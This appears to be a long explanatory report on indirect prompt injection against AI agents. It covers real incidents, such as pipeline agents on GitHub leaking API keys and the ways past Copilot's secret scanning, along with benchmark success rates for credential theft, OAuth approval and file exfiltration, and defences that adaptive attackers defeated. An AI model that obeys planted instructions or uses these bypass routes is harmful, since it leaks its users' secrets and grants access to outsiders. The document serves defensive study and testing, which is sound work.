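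| Agent | Where Guan planted the text | What leaked | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue and its comments | A Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | A part of an issue that people don't see | Four credentials, including a GitHub token and a Copilot token | A code change |

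According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, Anthropic's agent presented the stolen keys as "findings" of its security review. The agent's job is to report problems in a comment, so checking which tools it used would have revealed nothing wrong. The maintainers couldn't have left out the Anthropic and Gemini keys, because such an agent uses them to reach its own model.

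Copilot was the best protected. GitHub had removed sensitive environment variables from the agent's command line, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections. ThreatCluster, which reposted Guan's account, quotes him as saying he got past all three. The removed variables were still available elsewhere on the machine, the scanner didn't detect the secrets in altered form, and the agent pushed them to GitHub as part of a code change. The firewall had to allow this because the agent needs to push code to do its work.

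Not everyone could carry out these attacks. Outsiders normally submit a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and GitHub by default doesn't give secrets to jobs that a fork's pull request starts. Some teams change this setting so that their tools work on outside contributions. The headline of *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* therefore holds only in some configurations. Issues are a more open route, because the jobs they start normally do have access to secrets. The Copilot attack also needed a person to assign the issue to the agent.

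The vendors' responses are better evidence than usual that the flaws were real. Anthropic rated its own flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Google paid a $1,337 bounty. GitHub first described the Copilot problem as a known limitation of its architecture, then reopened the report and paid $500. In March 2026, it published plans for a firewall on outgoing traffic in GitHub Actions and for secrets that only particular jobs can use. The small bounties don't necessarily reflect the potential damage, which depends on what the leaked credentials allow. None of the accounts gives a success rate for the attacks.

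### How a pipeline differs from an endpoint agent

In Ines's case, the attacker has to wait until she asks for a summary. A pipeline can start as soon as a stranger opens an issue, so the attacker decides when the agent reads the text and can try again after a failure. The agent's public replies also help the attacker improve the next attempt. A low success rate is therefore even less reassuring for a pipeline than for an endpoint agent, although a maintainer might notice a long run of strange issues before one worked.

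An approval prompt is also of little use in a pipeline that runs at night, when nobody is there to answer it. The team has to decide in advance what the agent may do, and a hijacked agent can also use any tool the team allows for honest contributions. Ines, by contrast, could at least interrupt her agent if she saw it open the cloud console.

A pipeline is easier to defend in other ways. It usually runs on a machine that exists for a single job and contains no personal mailbox, browser cookies or password manager. Maintainers can list every secret the machine receives, whereas Ines probably couldn't list every credential on her laptop. Any change to the agent's settings on that machine disappears when the job ends, so the tool-server entry from the Codex attack would not survive.

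The secrets in a pipeline often belong to a whole organisation, and some of them can be used to publish software. An attacker with such a key could release a malicious version of the project to everyone who uses it. If the key appeared in a public comment, other people and automated scanners may have copied it too, so the maintainers have to replace the key even if they delete the comment, unless the key has already expired.

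## How often the attacks succeed in tests and appear on the open web

Most of the security companies that demonstrated these attacks did not report how often their attempts failed, but academic benchmarks report success rates. A benchmark runs an agent through hundreds of prepared cases, usually on copies of websites and computers where an attack can do no real harm, and measures how often the attack succeeds. Published rates range from under 1% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from what the researchers chose to count.

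### Trying and finishing

Besides the attack success rate, some researchers report an attempt rate, the share of cases in which the agent starts working towards the attacker's goal, whether or not it gets there. For $N$ cases, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, define the two as

$$\text{attempt rate} = \frac{N_{\text{attempted}}}{N}, \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{N_{\text{successful}}}{N}$$

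The difference between pursuing an attacker's task and completing it matters because an agent may fail only for lack of ability, as in the tests by Evtimov and colleagues. Cao and colleagues tried their attacks on UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens. It pursued the attacker's task in 79% of cases on an imitation of Amazon and 70% on an imitation of Messenger, but completed none of them. In one case, it found a message asking for the user's bank details, wrote that it should check its notes for the account number, and then went on opening messages. Its 0% success rate is not evidence of good judgement, because a more capable model with the same judgement would have sent the number.

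Whether an agent tried to carry out an attack is partly a matter of opinion, and researchers mostly leave that judgment to another language model that reads the record of the run. Cao and colleagues used a majority vote of three models, which in a sample of 100 runs matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that plants text in files and command output, includes a less clear case in which Gemini 2.5 Flash began to describe its work in the attacker's terms. The judging model classified the agent as compromised, but a rule-based check found no stolen credential and none of the changes the attacker wanted.

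### Two tests from 2025

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combines a virtual Ubuntu desktop with copies of three web platforms: a file-sharing service, a forum like Reddit and a workplace chat program. In each test case, the user asks the agent to find instructions online, such as how to install a package, and follow them on the computer. The attacker has added a comment, message or shared file claiming that some harmful step must come first. The 864 cases pair each of nine user tasks with each of 24 attacker goals, in four combinations of wording. The attacker aims to send out local files, delete or alter data, or disrupt the machine.

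These conditions favour the attacker, because the user has already asked the agent to follow instructions somebody wrote online. The Ohio State University team also started most runs on the page with the planted text, so that an agent couldn't avoid the attack by failing to reach the page. The team ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

By this measure, 66% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, which has long since been superseded, and 43% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's Operator had the lowest rate, 8%, but that figure assumes the user refuses every time Operator shows an injection warning or a permission request during the attack. When the researchers let Operator continue despite the warnings and requests, the rate rose to 31%. The rate for a user who reads some of the warnings would presumably be between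 the two.

Attempts and successes differ most where the attacker wants a copy of the user's files.

| Agent | File-sharing service: tried / succeeded | Forum: tried / succeeded | Chat: tried / succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 100% / 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 50% / 0% | 53% / 0% | 82% / 27% |
| Operator, user always agrees | 49% / 0% | 22% / 0% | 73% / 22% |
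| Operator, user always refuses | 20% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 8% / 3% |

No agent in the test got a file out through the forum or the file-sharing service. Deleting a file takes one command, but stealing it requires finding it, extracting its contents and posting them somewhere. Liao and colleagues think sending data also looked more natural in a chat program.

A later test ran 50 of the cases from the beginning, so the agent had to find its own way to the planted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the attack in 25 cases. In the others it got lost (15 cases), failed to finish the attacker's task (7) or ignored the text (3), and it did not recognise any of the attacks. Claude Opus 4.5, which is much better at using a computer, completed the attack in 38 of 46 cases (83%). Claude Opus 4.6 completed it in 25 of 50 and failed in the other 25 because it recognised the injection. The 50 cases were the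 ones that had worked best against earlier agents, so the success rates would probably be lower over the whole benchmark.

Cao and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, tested instructions that appear on screen as pop-ups, chat messages and emails. Their 306 cases use imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The attacker may want the agent to upload a file from the user's machine, enter its contents in a form, email private data, delete things or run a script. Cao and colleagues averaged the results over three runs, while Liao and colleagues took the worst of three.

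Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 17–46% of the attacks, depending on the platform, when it ran in Anthropic's software for operating a whole computer. Six models running in Browser Use, the open-source framework that SquareX also tested, completed 74–100% of the attacks on the Amazon pages and 30–50% of those in email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the six, completed 100% of the Amazon attacks in Browser Use but 32% in Anthropic's software. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Anthropic's extra layer of defence. That is plausible, but the attacker goals also differed between the two set-ups, so the layer may not explain the whole gap.

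Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 97% of the time when the user wanted it to reply to emails, but 17% of the time when the user wanted a summary of them. Sending data somewhere is much closer to replying than to summarising. A later experiment makes the lower rate less reassuring for Ines, who only wanted a summary.

### Small requests in 2026

In August 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Invisible Ink Threats*, argued that earlier benchmarks relied too much on spectacular goals such as wiping system files, which gain a real attacker little. Their benchmark, II-Bench, reuses the three kinds of web platform from the Ohio State test but asks for smaller things. An agent that is looking up how to install a package might also star the attacker's repository, install an additional package, or post the contents of a local file as a reply. Some of those files hold account credentials,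 and one kind lists the SSH keys that may log in to the machine. (Such a list contains public keys, so losing it is less serious than losing a private key.)

Seven agents each faced 444 cases. Between 52% (GPT-5.1) and 91% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of the attacks worked when the user gave only a general goal, compared with 37–74% when the user spelled out the procedure. Writing the planted instruction as code rather than prose raised the average success rate from 55% to 65%, presumably because the user's own task already involved running code from a web page.

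These figures are closer to attempt rates than to success rates, because Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent shows that it intends to carry out the instruction, whether or not it finishes. The figures don't show that Gemini 3.5 Flash would deliver nine files in ten.

They also tested what happens when a suspicious agent can ask the user. A language model playing a user without technical knowledge approved 55–83% of the requests, depending on the agent and platform. Three real non-experts who saw the same requests approved 69–77%. In all eight combinations of agent and platform, the attacks worked slightly more often when the agent could ask the user, by eight percentage points on average, though this finding is less reliable than the approval rates.

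The percentages are consistent with about 33 cases per combination, so a three-point rise would be a single case. The researchers had also picked combinations where attacks had previously done comparatively badly, and attack success on those would tend to rise in a second test anyway.

### OpenClaw and its relatives

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the actual OpenClaw software in June. Most benchmarks instead run a model inside a program that the researchers wrote for the purpose. They also tested two related systems, NemoClaw, which separates some processes, and SeClaw, which adds security measures and removes some features. Each of the 406 tasks runs in a fresh container with fake credentials. Every credential contains a unique marker, so a program can search for it in the agent's replies, messages,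 memory and logs, without needing a language model to judge the results.

Overall, 20–70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the platform. But only 100 of the tasks are indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. Others involve malicious add-ons the user installs, or credentials that leak during ordinary work. Sixty tasks test whether an attacker can make lasting changes to the agent's memory or settings, the danger Zenity's chat channel illustrated.

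| Model | Injection in OpenClaw | Injection in SeClaw | Lasting tampering in OpenClaw | Lasting tampering in SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65% | 32% | 78% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 26% | 77% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 73% | 60% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 71% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 23% | 10% | 32% |

The same hardening roughly halved the rates for the two OpenAI models but left the rates for the other three unchanged or higher. Niu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that SeClaw makes the agent send notifications through a tool with fixed fields. A model that left a credential out of a free-text message may include it when there is a field to fill. Success rates depend on both the model and its software, so a good result for Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw doesn't carry over to another product that uses the same model.

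### Shopping agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, found that attack success in online shopping also depends on the combination of model and software. Their benchmark, StakeBench, has 264 cases in a mock shop where the attacker can write reviews and product details. They ran two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and indirect injections succeeded in 42–69% of runs. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in one agent and by less than one point in the other.

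The attacker's goals include unwanted purchases, altered orders and the disclosure of payment or personal details. None involves API keys or integrations, so the success rates don't transfer to attacks involving them, but two other findings probably do. When the attacker promoted a product of the kind the user wanted, the attack worked in 71–79% of runs, compared with 28–31% for a product of another kind. In one set of cases, the success rate rose from 71% to 97% when the researchers placed the agent directly in front of the planted text. Some agents otherwise never reached it, so an agent that gets better at navigating a shop will encounter more of the attacker's text.

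### Approving an outsider's access

SquareX's agents approved OAuth grants because a website deceived them. Until recently, it was only an inference that planted text could have the same effect. Hossen, of the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, tested this directly in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October 2026), using agents he built on Browser Use with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

In the first scenario, a user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page describes an access review as holding up the work, and a link leads to a consent page on another site, where an outside app requests access to the account. In the second, the user asks the agent to complete any pending set-up tasks in a guide, and the guide gives an outsider's address for a webhook that will receive the account's billing events.

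The agents approved the app or registered the webhook in all 73 runs without a defence. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, they never did either in 92 runs, so the planted text caused the behaviour. In the run he reproduces, GPT-5.5 told the user afterwards that it had approved the access and that the export could now proceed.

The first scenario is clearly an injection, and it makes the finding about email summaries less reassuring. Summarizing email may have little to do with sending out private data, but the planted note made the approval look like part of the job. The second scenario is closer to the borderline cases because the user did ask the agent to complete pending tasks.

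The result may not translate to a 100% success rate against real products. The consent page had only one button, "Approve access", so the agent could refuse only by leaving the page. The test server did not ask for a second login or show the warning about an unknown app that Google might show. It recorded the approval without issuing a token. Hossen tested two models and one framework on pages he built himself, and nobody appears to have repeated the work yet. The models differed in a further test, in which the user authorised access to one account and the page asked for access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access to the wrong account in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

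### Tests with credentials as the target

GPT-5.5 behaved very differently in *Bad Memory* (2026), which plants instructions in files that an agent consults across sessions. One attack tried to extract credentials through the CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus never complied in ten trials each, while the weaker GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku sometimes did. Yet GPT-5.5 recommended the attacker's chosen payment card every time, and nearly every model could be led to use a tool without authorisation. This fits the view of Ye and colleagues that models mainly resist the attacks they recognise, which evidently don't include requests to approve an app to unblock a task.

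*GitInject* (2026) tests agents in build pipelines on GitHub Actions, the same setting as Guan's attacks. For one agent that reviews pull requests, the paper reports how often each model leaked a token in five attempts.

| Where the attacker's text was | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Description of the pull request | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

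GPT-5 disclosed the token every time the request was in the instruction file and never when it was in the description. This is expected if the model treats an instruction file as coming from the people who run the project. GPT-5.4 resisted both, but five attempts is a very small sample.

The larger benchmarks vary in whether they cover the two kinds of lasting damage at all.

| Test | Are credentials a target? | Is new, lasting access a target? |
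|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Local files in general | Not as a category |
| Cao and colleagues | Mostly personal files; an API key appears as an example | Not listed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, in some of the files | Not listed, though agents may install an attacker's package |
| Niu and colleagues | Yes, with marked credentials | Changes to the agent's memory and settings |
| Wang and colleagues (StakeBench) | No, but payment and personal details are | No |
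| Hossen | No | Yes, an access grant and a webhook |

### The public competition

Researchers write the attacks in a benchmark, and they may not be skilled attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited anyone to attack AI agents for $40,000 in prizes. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes took part in the work. Over about three weeks, 464 people made roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 18 involved agents with special-purpose tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that used a computer through screenshots.

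An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. By that standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, look at the result and improve it before submitting it for judging. They submitted only about 68,000 attempts, and 13% of those succeeded. Among all attempts, including many drafts, the rate was 3%.

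Participants also had two advantages that most attackers lack: they could see the conversation up to that point, and they knew the exact action they needed to cause. The organisers therefore call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That seems too strong, because the figures are averages over hundreds of people of mixed ability, and the best of them could succeed more often. The organisers also note that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

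Attack success rates from different tests don't belong in one ranking because the tests measure different things. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, at 0.5%, and the highest in the Ohio State team's run of 50 cases, at 83%. The competition's rate covers all attempts, including clumsy ones, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent hid the attack from the user. The Ohio State team used cases selected because they had worked before, and the user in them had asked the agent to follow instructions from the web.

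The competition held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent software, which most benchmarks replace with their own software. Developers of leading models also run their own tests, and Hossen notes that vendors of browser agents report that some attacks still succeed despite their defences. To interpret a reported success rate, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether success means one attempt or any of several, and whether the product's safeguards were on. For Operator, the safeguards alone lowered the rate from 31% to 8%.

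### Repeated attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. The earlier calculation for 20 planted documents has a general form. For $k$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1% and 100 attempts, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
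|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first and last rows use the lowest and highest rates from the competition. A model with a 0.5% attack success rate is much safer than one with an 8.5% rate if the attacker gets ten tries, but hardly safer if they get a thousand.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the chance of success. If a given text never works on half of the agents an attacker might target and works 2% of the time on the other half, the average success rate is still 1%. But 100 attempts on an agent picked at random have only about a 43% chance of succeeding, because half of the agents are immune. In general, the more the success rate varies between targets, the more the formula overstates the benefit of trying the same target again. If the text always works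 on 1% of targets and never works on the rest, repeated attempts on the same target don't increase the chance of success at all.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts, for instance by reading a pipeline agent's public replies, is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts, because $p$ rises over successive attempts.

In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants kept finding working attacks throughout the three weeks. But these totals combine hundreds of people, scenarios and texts, so they don't show how one attacker would fare after a hundred tries against one agent.

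If 100 users run the same product and their agents read the same page, the results will tend to agree because the model and the text are identical. An attack may therefore fail against all of them or succeed against a large share at once. The competition's organisers found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models, so even users of different products may share a weakness.

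By the same arithmetic, an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of failing ten times in a row. The ten trials in *Bad Memory* are therefore quite likely to miss a weakness of that size, and even an attack with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in twenty. An attack with a true rate of 45% would fail all five attempts in *GitInject* about as often. When a test this small records no successes, it rules out little more than an attack that works most of the time.

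### Outside the laboratory

Benchmarks measure how an agent responds to planted text, but not how many people plant it or what they gain. Counts of malicious content show only that the text was there. To confirm a theft, an investigator must also establish that an agent read and followed the text, and that the attacker obtained a secret or new access.

Niu and colleagues cite reports of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace for skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts. Skills exist to tell agents what to do, so agents give weight to the instructions in them, including hostile ones. But the figure counts skills, not installations, and a skill can also do its damage through an ordinary malicious script, without influencing the model. The AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found on a customer's machine is a single case, but an agent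 had begun to follow it before the company's software intervened.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes a hardware-based way for agents to prove their identity, discusses five documented incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. The selection covers different kinds of failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. The paper also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. About 24,000 secrets were in configuration files for MCP tool servers, and 2,117 of these were valid. Another study it cites, of 5,205 open-source tool servers, found that 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

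Secrets in public repositories make thefts by prompt injection harder to confirm. They can be exposed without a hijacked agent, so finding them there doesn't show that an injection stole anything. If a company finds someone misusing its key, an agent may have sent the key out months earlier, but the key could also have leaked in other ways.

The services record an agent's actions as its user's, so their records are little help in choosing between these explanations. Counts of confirmed victims are therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

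## Training the model to resist and filtering what it reads

Developers can try to lower these success rates by warning the model about planted instructions, training it to rank instructions by source, training it on attacks, or having a separate model check what it reads and does. All of these defences depend on a model judging text correctly, but the attacker writes that text and can often keep revising it until the model misjudges it.

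### Warnings in the system prompt

The simplest defence is to add a few sentences to the prompt. Spotlighting adds boundary markers like OpenClaw's, along with instructions for how the model should treat the text they mark. In Prompt Sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task. Both techniques depend on the model following the added text.

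He and colleagues tested both techniques on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents use mock email, Slack, travel and banking tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, attacks that imitated a message from the user succeeded 33% of the time without a defence, 28% with the repeated request and 35% with the markers. Cruder attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time in all three conditions, so the techniques had few successful attacks to prevent. Repeating the request helped more on Llama 3.3 70B, where it cut the imitation attack's success rate from 22% to 12%.

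Users can also word their requests more carefully. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises them not to ask an agent to review their email and take "whatever action is needed", because so much freedom makes it easier for planted text to influence the agent. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when tasks were vaguely worded, which supports this advice.

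### An order of authority

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy to train models to respect the ranking that role tags are supposed to express, with system first, then user, then tools. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. Willison explains in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that the researchers argued against refusing every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless. A model should instead consider whether a lower-ranking instruction supports or conflicts with the goals above it.

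Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, OpenAI's public dataset for training this behaviour, express the rule formally. Number the roles downwards from the system. Let $S_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$, and $R_i$ the responses still allowed once the model has taken that role into account. At the start, $R_0$ contains every possible response. Then

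$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i$$

unless the two sets have no response in common, in which case $R_i = R_{i-1}$.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one, and otherwise ignores it.

Taken literally, this rule leaves a gap for indirect prompt injection. Ines asked for a summary. If the supplier's document contains an instruction to register an SSH key, the agent can do both, so the two requests don't conflict and the rule doesn't exclude the injected instruction. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) adds that a model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, but the model then has to identify which instructions are malicious, which the hierarchy was supposed to make unnecessary. A system prompt that forbids any action the user didn't request would conflict with the injected instruction, provided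 the model can identify what the user requested.

Each training task in the dataset has a higher-ranking instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. An attacker model fills the slot with a message meant to make the model being trained break the instruction. The attacker tries the message on the current version of that model and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. A short program then checks the response, and the model being trained earns a reward if it obeyed the higher-ranking instruction.

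Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect a mistake about authority rather than a lack of ability. They used programs to grade the results because language models make mistakes as judges. They also included tasks where refusing is wrong, such as a request for a password that isn't confidential, because a model might otherwise learn to refuse whenever it sees the word "password".

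Training GPT-5 Mini this way raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. When human testers adapted their attacks, the model resisted in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8%. Its science and maths scores barely changed, but its win rate in preference comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

The human testers still succeeded in about one case in eight. The trained model also reached the top of OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI ran all these tests on its own model.

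More recent work has mostly looked for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates correct and incorrect responses by running two conflicting text-processing instructions as programs. Its training conflicts are between the system and the user, not between the user and a web page. Ranking instructions by source also protects the agent only if the model attributes each passage to the right source, and Ye and colleagues found that models often don't.

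### Training against automated attackers

In adversarial training, a developer collects injections that work against an agent and trains the agent to carry on with the user's task when it encounters them. OpenAI does this for the agent in its Atlas browser, using another model as the attacker.

OpenAI's attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and can do this several times before submitting a final version. Seeing the agent's full reasoning gives it an advantage over outsiders, who can't. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks, and then trains the browser agent on the attacks that still work.

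In one case, the attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says its attacker can cause harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps and has found strategies that its human testers missed. The company shipped a newly trained model to all Atlas users in December 2025 but published no success rates from before and after the update. It concedes that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

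Anthropic also trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections, and it published test results in November 2025. Its automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the Chrome extension.

| Model | Without safeguards | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
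|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The safeguards around the model made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.5 was no more resistant than Sonnet 4, while the improved safeguards cut every model's attack success rate by at least three quarters. These rates are per attack, so the share of environments where at least one of the 100 attempts worked could be much higher. Anthropic ran the test itself, on models it has since replaced. It writes that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. On its current help page, Anthropic still ranks prompt injection as the biggest risk for browser-using AI tools.

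A model trained on attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) examined whether training on a larger collection of attacks produces a safer agent. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), the researchers ran two published attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tested it with three kinds of attack it hadn't encountered.

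At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. With so few tasks, some of that gap could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks. Both tools checked for variety, but only in wording.

The researchers' system rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks had previously worked on them. The trained Qwen model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, so its improved safety didn't come from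 refusing to work.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that labels something as safe or suspicious. Developers can use one to check each page or email before the agent reads it, or to check an action before the agent takes it.

Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content that enters the context, looking for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. If they flag something, the software adjusts Claude's behaviour. Other classifiers discard what they flag, which stops the attack but may also remove information the user needs. In one test that Help Net Security describes, PromptGuard, a detector of this kind, blocked slightly more attacks than the retrained agent did, but the agent it protected completed only 16% of the user's tasks.

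Classifiers also raise false alarms. He and colleagues tested an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash on ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. The agent completed 58% of the tasks without a defence, 33% with a detector from the company Protect AI, and 35% with another detector called PIGuard.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) concedes that classifiers on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks. OpenAI compares the classifier's job to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In one example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, an email presented the collection of an employee's details as routine office work, and the attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests. Similarly, if the supplier's document says that customers must approve a new billing app, a classifier that reads only the document can't tell whether that's true.

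A filter also protects only the route it covers. Chu argues that a defence at one component can't detect an attack that goes through another. For example, a web page scanner would never have checked OpenClaw's contact cards.

A classifier that checks actions has more information to use, because it can compare the action with the user's request. OpenAI's Safe Url check detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. The software then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The check wouldn't catch an agent that adds an attacker's SSH key, because adding the key doesn't send out any private information.

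OpenAI says Safe Url is rarely needed because its safety training leads the agent to refuse in most of the attacks OpenAI knows about. Those known attacks exclude any that succeeded without being noticed.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, or with an automated attacker that has a small budget and doesn't target that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers. They chose an automated attack suited to each defence and gave it feedback and plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

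Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. The new rates were very different.

| What the defence relies on | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor | Over 90% |
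| A detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A test the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel | Every case |
| A test the attacker isn't supposed to know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

(RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.)

The MetaSecAlign paper originally reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues measured 96%. They measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used the benchmark's own fixed attacks, which made a nearly useless defence look excellent. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every case.

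These attackers had advantages that a stranger planting text on a web page would usually lack. Against the detectors, for example, the automated attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a well-funded attacker and didn't measure what an attack would cost. They also warn that the rates shouldn't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

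The training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had learned from attacks prepared in advance. The researchers note that in image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks during training. OpenAI's Atlas training and the work by Guo and colleagues both do this, so the 96% figure for MetaSecAlign doesn't show that they fail. It does mean that a low attack success rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence for any of these methods.

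### AttriGuard's second run

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, doesn't try to recognise malicious text. It tests whether the user's request or something the agent read caused a tool call. If Ines's agent proposes sending a file to an outside address after reading the supplier's document, the test works like this:

1. AttriGuard holds the call, and an auxiliary model rewrites the document. The rewrite keeps the facts but turns structured data into sentences and commands into third-person statements. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text asks for the report. The strictest setting also weakens any reasons given for an action.
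2. The agent runs again with the same request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten document.
3. If the same call reappears, AttriGuard lets the original go ahead. If the agent picks the same tool but different details, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.
4. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

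The idea behind this is a quantity that He and colleagues call the control effect. Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that the agent makes call $c$ after reading the original text, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ the probability if the text could inform the agent but not steer it. Then

$$\text{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

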